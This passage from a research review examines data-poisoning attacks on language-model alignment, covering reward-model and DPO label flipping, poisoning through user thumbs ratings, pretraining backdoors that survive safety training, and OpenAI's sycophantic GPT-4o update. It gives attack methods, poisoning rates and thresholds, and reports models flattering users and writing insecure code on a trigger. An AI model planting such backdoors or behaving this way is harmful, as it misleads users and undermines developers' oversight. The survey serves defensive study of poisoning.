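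Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted increased over the rounds and reached at least 10% by the end. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded, 11 of the 12 positive ones and 7 of the 12 negative ones. Clean reward models explain only part of this difference. The one for HH-RLHF disfavoured negative mentions much more than positive ones, but the one for SHP did not disfavour negative mentions. The policy also seems to have learned praise more easily than criticism, because fine-tuning alone on SHP produced 19.3% positive mentions and 6.3% negative ones from the same number of demonstrations.

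These figures describe the top-ranked of 32 responses, so a user who receives a single unranked response may see the mention less often. If the policy copies its training data faithfully, its single responses should lag about one round behind the top-ranked ones, which would put positive mentions on HH-RLHF at roughly 57% after the second round and 95% after the third. PaLM 2 judged the tone of each mention and agreed with human labels 90.2% of the time overall, but only 80.0% of the time for negative mentions on HH-RLHF.

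The most successful attacks would also be the easiest to notice. A model that praises Pfizer in reply to a question about bread would soon be withdrawn from public use. Baumgärtner and colleagues call such results over-aggressive and suggest that an attacker might prefer to limit mentions of the company to certain prompts. An attack that reaches 10% or 15% could be more useful than one that reaches 99.8%.

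### Poisoning only one stage

In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the reward data. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimated the effect of poisoning only one of them, but did not train separate policies to test the estimates.

To test poisoned demonstrations with a clean reward model, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean model rerank the responses from the fully poisoned runs. After fine-tuning and after the first round, some samples mentioned the target, but the clean model rarely ranked one of them first. It did so only once most samples mentioned the target. By then, the poisoned reward model had already shaped the policy, so the later rounds overstate what poisoned demonstrations could achieve alone. On HH-RLHF, the mentions would probably fade, because a reward model that prefers the original response 70% to 86% of the time would tend to select against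 them. This is why Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest drawing the two datasets from separate sources.

Of the 24 attacks, every one in which the fine-tuned policy produced the attacker's chosen mention more than 5.3% of the time went on to succeed. From this pattern, the researchers infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model, and not the demonstrations, would probably need a target that the clean policy already mentions that often. Very few names appear in 5% of responses to unrelated prompts.

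In these runs, every attack that started above the 5.3% threshold succeeded, but six of the 18 successful attacks started below it, including the one on refugees, which reached 99.7%. Another reported threshold is that the reward model had to prefer the attacker's text in at least 82.8% of test pairs. However, one attack succeeded at 71.4%, and three failed at 87% or more. These numbers describe runs with one policy model and one training method, and would probably change in another pipeline.

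The argument doesn't depend on the exact thresholds. Clean demonstrations leave the mention so rare that selection has almost no examples of it to favor, and a clean reward model gives it no advantage when it does appear. Poisoning both stages removes both obstacles, and an attacker can do this with a single set of injected pairs if the developer uses the same public dataset for both stages.

### Ratings from an ordinary user

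Injecting pairs requires access to a dataset. Hillel and colleagues asked whether a chatbot user, who can only write prompts and rate responses, could have a similar effect.

The attack gets around the restriction by putting the text in the prompt. The user gives the model a true statement and a false one and asks it to repeat one of them at random. The user rates the response up if the model repeats the false statement, and can rate it down if the model repeats the true one. The feedback data then contains a false statement that the user wrote but that counts as the model's response.

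The random choice matters because training has the largest effect on a response that the model gives about half the time. It has very little effect on a false claim that the model would never make, or on one that the prompt forces it to make every time. Hillel and colleagues also want the prompt to resemble questions that other users will ask, so that the change carries over to those questions.

They trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from individual ratings and does not need pairs. For a response y with rating f, which is +1 for thumbs up and −1 for thumbs down, the loss is

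1 − σ( f · β · [ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − z₀(x) ] ).

KTO and DPO both use a log-ratio to measure how much the policy has changed a response's probability from the reference policy. DPO compares this value with the value for a second response, while KTO compares it with z₀(x), the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy on that prompt. In KTO, a thumbs-up therefore trains the policy to raise a response's probability by more than the policy has typically changed.

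Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, KTO gives little weight to a rating that strongly contradicts what the policy has learned, because its gradient is largest when the expression inside σ is zero and shrinks in both directions. This could offer some protection against false ratings late in training. At the start, however, the policy equals the reference policy, so the expression is zero for every example and a malicious rating has as much weight as an honest one.

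### How much the ratings changed

The experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The ordinary feedback came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that Zephyr had already been trained on, so this feedback should have changed the model very little. The planted content included facts about an invented animal called a wag, four false financial headlines, and code that skips a security check when it connects to a website.

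Hillel and colleagues first measured the result with multiple-choice questions, scoring how often the model gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than the ordinary one.

| Planted content | Poisoned ratings / all ratings | Without poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, random-choice prompt | 200 / 2,000 | 5% | 51% |
| Same, with a normal question added to the prompt | 200 / 2,000 | 5% | 65% |
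| Same facts, attacker writes the responses directly | 200 / 2,000 | 5% | 97% |
| Financial headlines, fewer ordinary ratings | 1,000 / 3,000 | 26.75% | 85% |
| Financial headlines, more ordinary ratings | 1,000 / 11,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 / 5,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The results for the invented animals are the most worrying for a developer who trains on raw feedback, because one person could submit 200 ratings in a few days. The gap between 65% and 97% shows how much the attacker loses by having to work through the model's responses. The code experiment needed 2,000 poisoned ratings, more than the few hundred that Hillel and colleagues emphasise when discussing it.

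Increasing the ordinary ratings from 2,000 to 10,000 did not help much, and the false headlines still won 73% of the time. This resembles a backdoor trigger, because the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do not compete with the false ones. The experiment is somewhat unfair to the defender, because its ordinary feedback was a sample of unrelated conversations. Unlike wags, which nobody else asks a chatbot about, the Federal Reserve is a subject many people ask about, and some of them would rate accurate answers up.

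A model that is indifferent between two answers scores about 50% on a multiple-choice test, so 51% for the invented animals means that the model lost its strong preference for the ordinary answer. The score doesn't measure how often users would encounter the false claim.

A revised version of the paper tests free-form answers, with GPT-4o scoring them for the planted claims (70% of the weight) and for subtler signs of their influence. The effects were much weaker than in the multiple-choice tests, except for insecure code. These runs also needed a lower learning rate and three passes over the data, because the model's output tended to collapse under the original settings. Hillel and colleagues report that the vulnerability persists under both DPO and KTO, which suggests that it does not come from one loss function. But the evidence that a user can change the model's output for all users is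 considerably stronger for insecure code than for false facts.

The ratings were also simulated. A script combined the prompts with prewritten statements and assigned the ratings, so no person held these conversations with a live chatbot. The experiments cover one fairly small model, and Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may already filter such feedback. The researchers contacted several large providers before publishing. Their results show that a few hundred ratings can change a model if a developer trains on them directly without filtering.

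### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably sycophantic. User ratings contributed to this unwanted change, with no attacker involved. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

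OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable responses, so they probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

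A small change in the weights given to reward signals can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a flattering response 0.5 below a plain one, while the user signal scores it 1.5 above. The reference policy produces both equally often, and β is 0.1. With the main signal alone, the optimal policy flatters 0.7% of the time. This rises to 27% if the user signal gets 20% of the total weight, and to 73% if it gets 30%. At 30%, the main signal still has most of the weight, but its 0.5-point penalty for flattery is too small to offset the user signal's 1.5-point bonus.

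The ratings could all have been honest, with people pressing thumbs-up because they liked a response when they read it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the days after the release, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The developers of the *CharacterFlywheel* chatbot had a similar problem when their thumbs-up predictor rewarded flattery.

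OpenAI's tests missed the problem for reasons that would also apply to a deliberate attack. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the reward, so it was likely to share the reward's bias. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

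This account cannot show how much of the change came from the ratings. The update also included changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to its training data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it found no evidence of a broad effect.

The episode confirms that a major developer has used raw thumbs ratings as a source of reward, as the attack by Hillel and colleagues assumes. It does not confirm that one user could plant a false fact in the same way. Hillel and colleagues trained the policy directly on the rated responses, so the user's false statement became training text. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI describes, the policy trains on responses it has just written. A chatbot flatters people often enough for a reward to reinforce flattery, but it would almost never describe an invented animal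 unless someone asked it to.

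## DPO and the number of labels an attacker needs, 2024–2026

DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so a false label can affect behaviour without first passing through a reward model. This removes one of the obstacles that made PPO hard to poison, but DPO is not always easy to poison. In experiments since 2024, attackers have succeeded with 0.5% of the pairs in one setting and mostly failed with 10% in another. Several theoretical papers have tried to derive from the DPO loss how many labels an attacker needs.

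### Backdoors in three 7-billion-parameter models

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated Rando and Tramèr's jailbreak backdoor with DPO instead of PPO. They poisoned the same 42,537 harmlessness pairs from Anthropic and trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters, mostly with β = 0.1.

The paper compares an attacker who poisons pairs at random with one who poisons the pairs that have the most influence on DPO training. The second attacker needs access to a copy of the victim's model trained on clean data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of responses to 200 test prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings for Llama 2 were as follows.

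| Poisoning rate (harmlessness pairs) | Random pairs, 2 epochs | Random pairs, 5 epochs | Influential pairs, 2 epochs | Influential pairs, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 3.43 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.32 |

After five epochs, about 212 influential pairs had the same effect on this scale as about 1,700 random ones. After two epochs, the influential pairs had hardly any effect, so the 0.5% figure depends on fairly long training.

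The result looks somewhat weaker on a second measure. A clean reward model scored responses with and without the trigger, and the gap between the scores measures how much harm the trigger adds. At five epochs, poisoning 212 influential pairs (0.5%) produced a gap of 2.46, while random poisoning produced gaps of 0.08 at 0.5%, 3.02 at 4% and 4.26 at 5%. The two measures disagree about whether 4% or 5% random poisoning did more damage, so I would not give much weight to a difference of half a point on the GPT-4 scale.

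The threshold also varies by model. For Mistral, the gap after five epochs was only 1.62 with 0.5% influential pairs but 4.57 with 1%.

An ordinary annotator could not easily carry out the stronger attack, because it requires seeing the whole dataset and the influential pairs differ from model to model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% most influential pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. The results for random pairs are therefore a better guide to what an annotator could do. Poisoning DPO with random pairs took 4–5% of the data, about the same as for PPO. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025), the longer preprint of the study, concludes that DPO showed no additional vulnerability to random poisoning.

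Rando and Tramèr gained nothing from poisoning the clearest pairs instead of random ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO is protected from this kind of selection because it first learns a reward and then trains the policy to maximize it. But the two studies selected pairs by different criteria, so a better choice of pairs might still work against PPO. The preprint lists this as a question for future work.

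Attacks without a trigger were much harder. On Mistral, even random backdoor poisoning worked better than untriggered poisoning of influential pairs. Without a trigger, flipping 25% of the labels on influential pairs had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Random flipping at 50% turns an 80/20 preference into 50/50, so the labels no longer carry information about which response is safer. An attack on that scale mostly cancels the safety training rather than teaching the model to be harmful.

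### The same backdoor under other losses

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applied the backdoor to DPO, IPO, KTO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), and questioned the robustness of all four. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference policy.

The formulas suggest that IPO should offer limited protection. Even when all the labels agree, IPO's target is a change of only 1/(2β) in the log-odds. With β = 0.1 that is 5, which multiplies the odds of the attacker's response by 148. In a choice between two responses, one that started at 0.1% would reach 13%, and one that started at 30% would reach 98%. The limit helps against text the policy rarely writes, but hardly at all against a harmful answer it already gives fairly often.

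### Learning the ranking without writing the text

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports its weak DPO results in an appendix, while the rest of the study poisons supervised fine-tuning. The experiment adapts the training pipeline of PoisonBench, a benchmark by Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) that measures how vulnerable language models are to poisoned preference data. The attacker wants the model to express an unsolicited negative view of AI whenever a prompt touches on the subject. In each poisoned pair, the chosen response expresses this view and the rejected one gives similar information without it.

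The poisoned pairs made up 10% of the DPO data. Training lasted one epoch and started from publicly available fine-tuned models, so the attacker had no influence on the earlier fine-tuning.

| Model | Poisoned pairs with the attacker's response ranked first, before and after DPO | Attack success rate, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

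Qwen learned the ranking slightly better than Pythia but produced the behaviour far less often. This is possible because the DPO loss depends only on how the gap between two log-probabilities changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training moves the log-probability of the chosen response, which is the attacker's text, from −150 to −152, and that of the rejected response from −140 to −165. With β = 0.1, the DPO margin grows from 0 to 0.1 × (25 − 2) = 2.3, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10. The policy now ranks the attacker's text well ahead of the alternative, but is about 7 times (e²) less likely to write it than before training.

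The probability has gone to responses outside the pair. For example, on prompts about AI, a model might write hostile answers 1% of the time, answers like the rejected ones 9% of the time, and other kinds of answer 90% of the time. If training cuts answers like the rejected ones to 0.1% and the other kinds absorb the difference, the odds of a hostile answer over one like the rejected response rise from 1:9 to 10:1, but users would still see a hostile answer only 1% of the time.

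Unlike DPO's loss, the supervised fine-tuning loss falls only if the target text becomes more probable. In the same paper's fine-tuning experiments, attacks succeeded on 82% to 100% of test prompts at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%. Those experiments used other models and tasks, and in some the attacker wanted only a particular answer option or a one-word label, so part of the gap between the two methods comes from differences in task difficulty.

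Another weakness is that the ranking test used the pairs from training, while the attack success rate came from new prompts. The models may have memorised which response wins in the poisoned pairs without learning a general preference for hostility to AI. Having the models rank new pairs would have distinguished memorisation from a general preference. The experimenters also ran each configuration only once.

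Attacks on DPO can succeed more often than this. The angry-tone backdoor of Dutta and colleagues, also at a poisoning rate of 10%, succeeded on about 86% of prompts. Complying with a request is probably a much smaller change for a model than volunteering an opinion. The harmful responses in Anthropic's data, which Pathmanathan and colleagues used, also came from language models answering the request.

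### What one flipped label does

To get from experiments to a general bound, theorists simplify the policy. A *log-linear* policy describes each response by a fixed list of features ψ(x, y) and learns only a weight for each feature:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ exp(θ · ψ(x, y)).

The features could be a frozen language model's numerical representation of a text. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves that flipping a label has an unusually simple effect on DPO for such a policy.

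Take a pair in which A is chosen and B is rejected, and let Δψ = ψ(x, A) − ψ(x, B). The log-odds of A over B are θ · Δψ, because the normalising sum cancels. The DPO margin is therefore

h = β(θ · Δψ − c),

where c is the reference policy's log-odds. With the true label, the loss is −log σ(h) and its gradient with respect to θ is −σ(−h) · βΔψ. With the flipped label, the loss is −log σ(−h) and its gradient is +σ(h) · βΔψ. The flip changes the gradient by the difference:

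[σ(h) + σ(−h)] · βΔψ = βΔψ,

because σ(h) and σ(−h) always add up to 1. The margin h has dropped out, and with it the current state of the policy.

| Margin h | Gradient with the true label | Gradient with the flipped label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −0.047 βΔψ | +0.953 βΔψ | βΔψ |
| 0 | −0.5 βΔψ | +0.5 βΔψ | βΔψ |
| −3 | −0.953 βΔψ | +0.047 βΔψ | βΔψ |

Flipping a preference label removes the original label's gradient and adds one in the opposite direction. The weights on these two gradients add up to the same total whichever label the policy currently agrees with.

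### The minimum number of flips

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a policy with weights θ†. Training ends where the gradient of the total loss is zero. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†, which measures how strongly the clean data push the policy away from the target. The attack succeeds exactly when the flipped labels together shift the gradient at θ† by −g†.

The proof assumes that no feature vector is longer than 1. The difference between two of them is then at most 2 long, and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. K flips together can shift it by at most 2βK, so

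K ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β).

If β is 0.1 and ‖g†‖ is 30, the attacker needs at least 150 flips. An attacker who accepts an approximate result, with a leftover gradient of size ε, can use ‖g†‖ − ε instead of ‖g†‖ to calculate this minimum.

The number of flips needed can be much higher than the bound, which assumes that every flip produces a shift of the maximum length in exactly the right direction. The attacker can only flip labels that exist, and there may be no combination whose shifts add up to the required vector. Deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large dataset.

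A second bound takes the directions into account. Let B be the length of the longest shift, and let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between the shifts of any two pairs. An exact attack with K flips is impossible unless

K + μK(K − 1) ≥ (‖g†‖ / B)².

In the example, with B = 0.2, the right-hand side is 150². The minimum number of labels stays at 150 if μ is 1, but rises to 470 if μ is 0.1 and to 22,500 if all the shifts are at right angles to one another. It rises because the shifts from varied comparisons are harder to combine in one direction. This bound may not help much in a real dataset, however, since two nearly identical comparisons are enough to bring μ close to 1.

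In these terms, a trigger lets an attacker use fewer poisoned labels because it can have its own feature, and honest pairs without the trigger do not affect that feature's weight. Those pairs still counteract changes to the weights of features that triggered and ordinary prompts share.

The paper's small experiment on real data uses pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, with features from a frozen DistilBERT model. Flipping 7 of 50 labels moved the retrained policy about 0.224 from the clean one, while policies trained on the recovered flips were about 0.012 from their targets. But the researchers had created each target by flipping seven labels themselves, so they knew in advance that seven would be enough. The experiment confirms that the algebra works for a log-linear policy, but it doesn't show how many flips an attacker would need for a harmful target of their own choosing.

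### Neural policies and linear rewards

For a neural network, flipping a label still changes the gradient by exactly β[∇log π(A|x) − ∇log π(B|x)], but this vector changes as the network trains. If the flips cancel the gradient at the target, training can stop there, but the loss may have other stopping points and training may never reach the target.

A similar result holds for Bradley–Terry reward models. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, flipping a label shifts the gradient of the reward model's loss by Δψ. The shift has no factor of β because fitting the reward doesn't involve the KL penalty.

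That determines how a flipped label affects the reward model. The policy's behavior after training also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the kinds of policy the network can represent. Rando and Tramèr's 212 poisoned pairs, for instance, corrupted the reward model without giving the policy a clear backdoor.

### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* gives bounds for an attacker who adds pairs to a dataset. The policies and rewards are again linear in fixed features. The attacker knows everything about the training set-up and can write two responses whose features differ in any way the attack requires.

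Let n be the number of honest pairs, λ the strength of an extra penalty on large weights (in DPO, on departing from the reference weights), and D the distance between the target's weights and those of the reference policy. The constant ξ ≈ 0.278 is the largest value of z/(1 + e^z). Ignoring rounding and the attacker's tolerance for error, the bounds for single responses are roughly as follows.

| Method | Number of added pairs | What the bound establishes |
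|---|---|---|
| RLHF | (λ‖ω†‖² + 2n‖ω†‖) / ξ | This many are enough |
| DPO | (nβ + λ) · ‖θ̄ − θ†‖ · (3‖θ†‖ + ‖θ_ref‖) / ξ | This many are enough |
| DPO | λD² / ξ − n | At least this many are necessary |

Here ω† contains the reward weights that make the target policy optimal, and θ̄ contains the policy weights that the honest data alone would produce.

These bounds are very loose for realistic numbers. With 42,500 honest pairs, λ = 1 and reward weights of length 1, the RLHF bound guarantees success with about 305,000 added pairs, about seven times the size of the honest dataset. For DPO with λ = 1 and D = 10, the attacker needs at least 359 − n added pairs, where n is the number of honest pairs, so the bound is negative for any dataset with more than 359 honest pairs. With 42,500 honest pairs, the DPO bound is positive only if D is greater than about 109.

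The lower bound is much more informative when the attacker writes the whole dataset. In that case there is also an upper bound of the same form, so the number of pairs the attacker needs grows with the square of the distance to the target.

The paper also compares the two methods by dividing DPO's lower bound by RLHF's upper bound. It concludes that DPO becomes less susceptible *relative to* RLHF as the target gets further from the reference policy. The comparison is uninformative whenever DPO's lower bound is negative, as in the example above. The paper acknowledges this and argues that attackers' targets usually differ greatly from the reference policy. Even so, I don't think the comparison gives a developer with a large dataset much reason to prefer DPO.

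The upper bounds in these results, which show how many pairs are enough for the attack, grow with the size n of the original dataset, but the lower bound for DPO falls as n grows. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* therefore overstates the results when it summarises them as showing that the attacker needs a number of pairs that grows in proportion to the original dataset.

### Fewer flips for the same reward

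Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) show in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that a label-flipping plan often uses more flips than it needs. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores depend only on each response's total number of wins. Suppose an attacker turns ten of A's wins over B into losses, and ten of B's wins over C into losses. A's total falls by ten, C's rises by ten and B's stays the same. Turning ten of A's wins over C into losses changes the totals in the same way, with 10 flips instead of 20.

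A reward model with fixed features works similarly. The labels affect the fitted reward only through one sum per feature. If there are many more pairs than features, many different sets of labels produce the same sums and so the same reward, and the attacker can use the set with the fewest changes. Llama 2 7B represents a text with 4,096 numbers and the harmlessness dataset has over 42,000 pairs, so pairs outnumber features by more than ten to one. In experiments, Kusaka and colleagues reduced the number of label flips in existing attacks, with the largest reductions when features were few relative to pairs.

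They also prove bounds on the minimum. Write the planned label changes as a list with one number per pair, and let v be the part of that list that affects the feature sums. (Mathematically, v is the projection of the list onto the space spanned by the feature differences.) If cost means the number of flips, the minimum is at least

‖v‖² / max|vᵢ|.

For instance, suppose 1,000 pairs all differ by the same amount in a single feature, and a plan flips 100 labels, 60 towards the target and 40 away from it. Every entry of v is 0.02, and the bound is 1,000 × 0.0004 / 0.02 = 20, which is the plan's net effect. The upper bound uses the same projection and never exceeds the number of labels flipped in the original plan. An attacker can therefore avoid more flips when more of the plan's flips cancel each other out.

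The proofs assume that the attacker sees the whole dataset and can change the probability of a label by any amount, for example from 80% to 65%. They also assume that the developer minimises the expected loss. With one label per pair, an attacker can only flip it or leave it alone, so the minimum number of labels needed in practice may be higher. The bounds above also require fixed features, whereas developers normally train the whole network. Still, the result suggests that the number of labels an untrusted annotator supplied is not enough to judge the risk they pose, since a well-chosen set can have the same effect as a much larger, carelessly chosen one.

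### Does a smaller β help the attacker?

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β made the attack more effective on backdoored Llama 2 models with poisoning rates of 4% and 5%. They attribute this to a lower β allowing the policy to move further from the reference policy. The bound K ≥ ‖g†‖/(2β) seems to imply the opposite, that a smaller β protects the model, because each flip shifts the gradient less and the attacker needs more of them.

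The conflict disappears once g† is written out:

g† = −β Σᵢ σ(−hᵢ) Δψᵢ + λ(θ† − θ_ref).

The sum runs over the honest pairs, with margins hᵢ measured at the target policy. The honest labels' pull contains the same factor β as the attacker's flips. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* correctly says that a smaller β may require more flips to cancel a fixed g†, but g† changes with β.

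In the two-response example, the reference policy writes A 70% of the time, and 80 of 100 labels favour A. The attacker flips some of those 80 labels to make the fully trained policy write B at least half the time. Let the feature difference between A and B be 1, so that each flip shifts the gradient by β.

| β | Honest pull at the target | Shift per flip | Flips needed, λ = 0 | Flips needed, λ = 1 |
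|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 129.0 | 2 | 65 | 65 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 20.2 | 0.5 | 41 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.1 | 33 | 41 |
| 0.01 | 0.302 | 0.01 | 31 | impossible |

Without the extra penalty, lowering β from 2 to 0.1 makes each flip 20 times weaker and the honest pull 40 times weaker, so the attacker needs about half as many flips. At a high β, the attacker needs a large majority of labels favoring B to overcome the reference policy's preference for A. As β approaches zero, a bare majority is enough, which takes just over 30 flips.

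In the last column, a smaller β does protect the model, because the penalty λ pulls the weights back towards the reference policy with a force that does not shrink with β. At β = 0.01, the 80 available flips are too weak to overcome it. The theoretical papers include this penalty because it guarantees a single best solution, but the standard DPO loss does not contain it.

A smaller β also reduces the number of added pairs guaranteed to be enough for an attack on DPO, because the main term of this upper bound is nβ. This assumes the attacker can still write pairs with the required feature differences. In classic RLHF too, once the reward model favours the attacker's response, a smaller β makes the policy favour it more strongly.

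This analysis describes fully trained policies, whereas real runs stop early. A small β makes every gradient smaller, but Pathmanathan and colleagues trained with RMSprop, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size and so should remove most of the resulting slowdown in the attack. With a small β, the log-odds must also change a lot before the margin becomes large and the gradient fades. The policy can therefore keep moving towards the attacker's preferences for longer, which fits the finding that extra epochs strengthened the backdoor.

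Raising β is an expensive way to resist poisoning, though, because it weakens the honest labels too.

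## Poison in several training stages, 2024–2026

Developers train a language model in stages, so a behaviour planted in the pretraining text or the demonstrations reaches users only if it survives the later stages. Training on clean data in those stages may remove it. An attacker who can also corrupt the preference data can use that data to preserve a behaviour planted through the demonstrations.

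### Backdoors and later safety training

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues made this question prominent with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when a trigger was present, for instance by writing code with security flaws, and then gave them ordinary safety training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the code backdoor stayed active through PPO with a reward for helpful, honest and harmless responses. In one configuration, the trigger produced flawed code slightly more often after PPO than before. This could be noise, or the model may have become better at writing code.

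The experiment shows little about how an outsider could plant such a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues used large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data, and in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) question whether a real attacker would have that much access to fine-tuning data. They instead poisoned the pretraining text, which developers scrape from the web, where anyone can publish. They trained five models from scratch, with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text. They then trained each model with SFT and DPO on clean data.

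| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After clean SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persists, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Persists, more clearly in larger models |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Persists |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe responses |

The gibberish attack still worked when poisoned text made up only 0.001% of the corpus, or about a million tokens.

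Only the jailbreak attack failed, perhaps because it was the only one that the clean data directly countered. That data included Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, which train a model to answer harmful requests safely. It did not train the model to avoid gibberish, because the model never wrote any without the trigger. The jailbreak trigger still changed the model's output, often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer, so clean training may not be the only reason the attack failed.

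### The number of poisoned examples or their share

Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, but developers normally use more text for larger models. The extra text makes larger models harder to poison if an attack needs a fixed share of the data, but not if it needs a fixed number of documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. Every model trained with 250 poisoned documents learned to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack worked almost equally well on both.

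Results for fine-tuning were similar. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total. According to the formula they fitted to these runs, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and 34 in the largest, though they caution that other formulas could fit the same range. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch its answer to German on a trigger, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes they tried.

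The earlier ten-label example suggests this result, since the extra clean examples did not contain the trigger. Without a trigger, the honest examples compete with the poisoned ones. Cutting A's share to one half in that example took about 137 poisoned labels against 100 honest ones, and would take about 274 against 200. I therefore expect the number of poisoned examples to matter most for attacks with a rare trigger, and their fraction of the data to matter most for attacks that try to change a behaviour everywhere. A common trigger falls in between, because honest data also contain it. The theoretical guarantees that grow with the number of honest pairs are consistent with this, since they must also cover targets that the honest pairs oppose.

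There is less evidence on preference data. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, using five times as many ordinary ratings lowered the success rate of the false headlines only from 85% to 73%. But the main experiments on reward models and DPO varied the poisoning rate in a dataset of fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned examples changed together and their effects can't be separated.

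The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more complicated behaviour. They wanted a model that operates a computer through typed commands to respond to a trigger by issuing a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, then post-trained it on clean data. With a rare string as the trigger and 0.1% of the corpus poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the final model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4%.

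Hu and colleagues' backdoor barely worked, even with ten times as many poisoned documents as the gibberish attack needed. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Souly and colleagues measured gibberish straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured commands after three further stages. They also kept the corpus the same size, so their experiment cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents caused the decline. Each of these lower-rate results comes from a single run, and an intermediate rate of 0.01% gave only 0.8%.

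### What 100 clean examples can do

Souly and colleagues also tested how easily later training weakens a backdoor. They took two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that already switched to German after the trigger, one trained on 90 poisoned examples and the other on 180. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned both models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and 100 brought its success rate below 30%, though not to zero. In a similar test on Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model poisoned during continued pretraining, 2,000 examples brought the rate close to zero.

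These examples did not contain the trigger, so Souly and colleagues did not need to know it, but they did need to know that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German. In a separate experiment on Llama, where the later training data was unrelated to the planted behaviour, it took about 100,000 clean examples to nearly eliminate a jailbreak backdoor. The models and behaviours differ, but the gap suggests that the content of the clean data matters more than the amount.

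Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a realistic test of safety training. It used supervised examples of one simple behaviour and no preference training. They also note that *Sleeper Agents* found backdoors most persistent in larger models and in models that reason in a hidden scratchpad, and that supervised safety training worked best against the backdoors, especially in smaller models.

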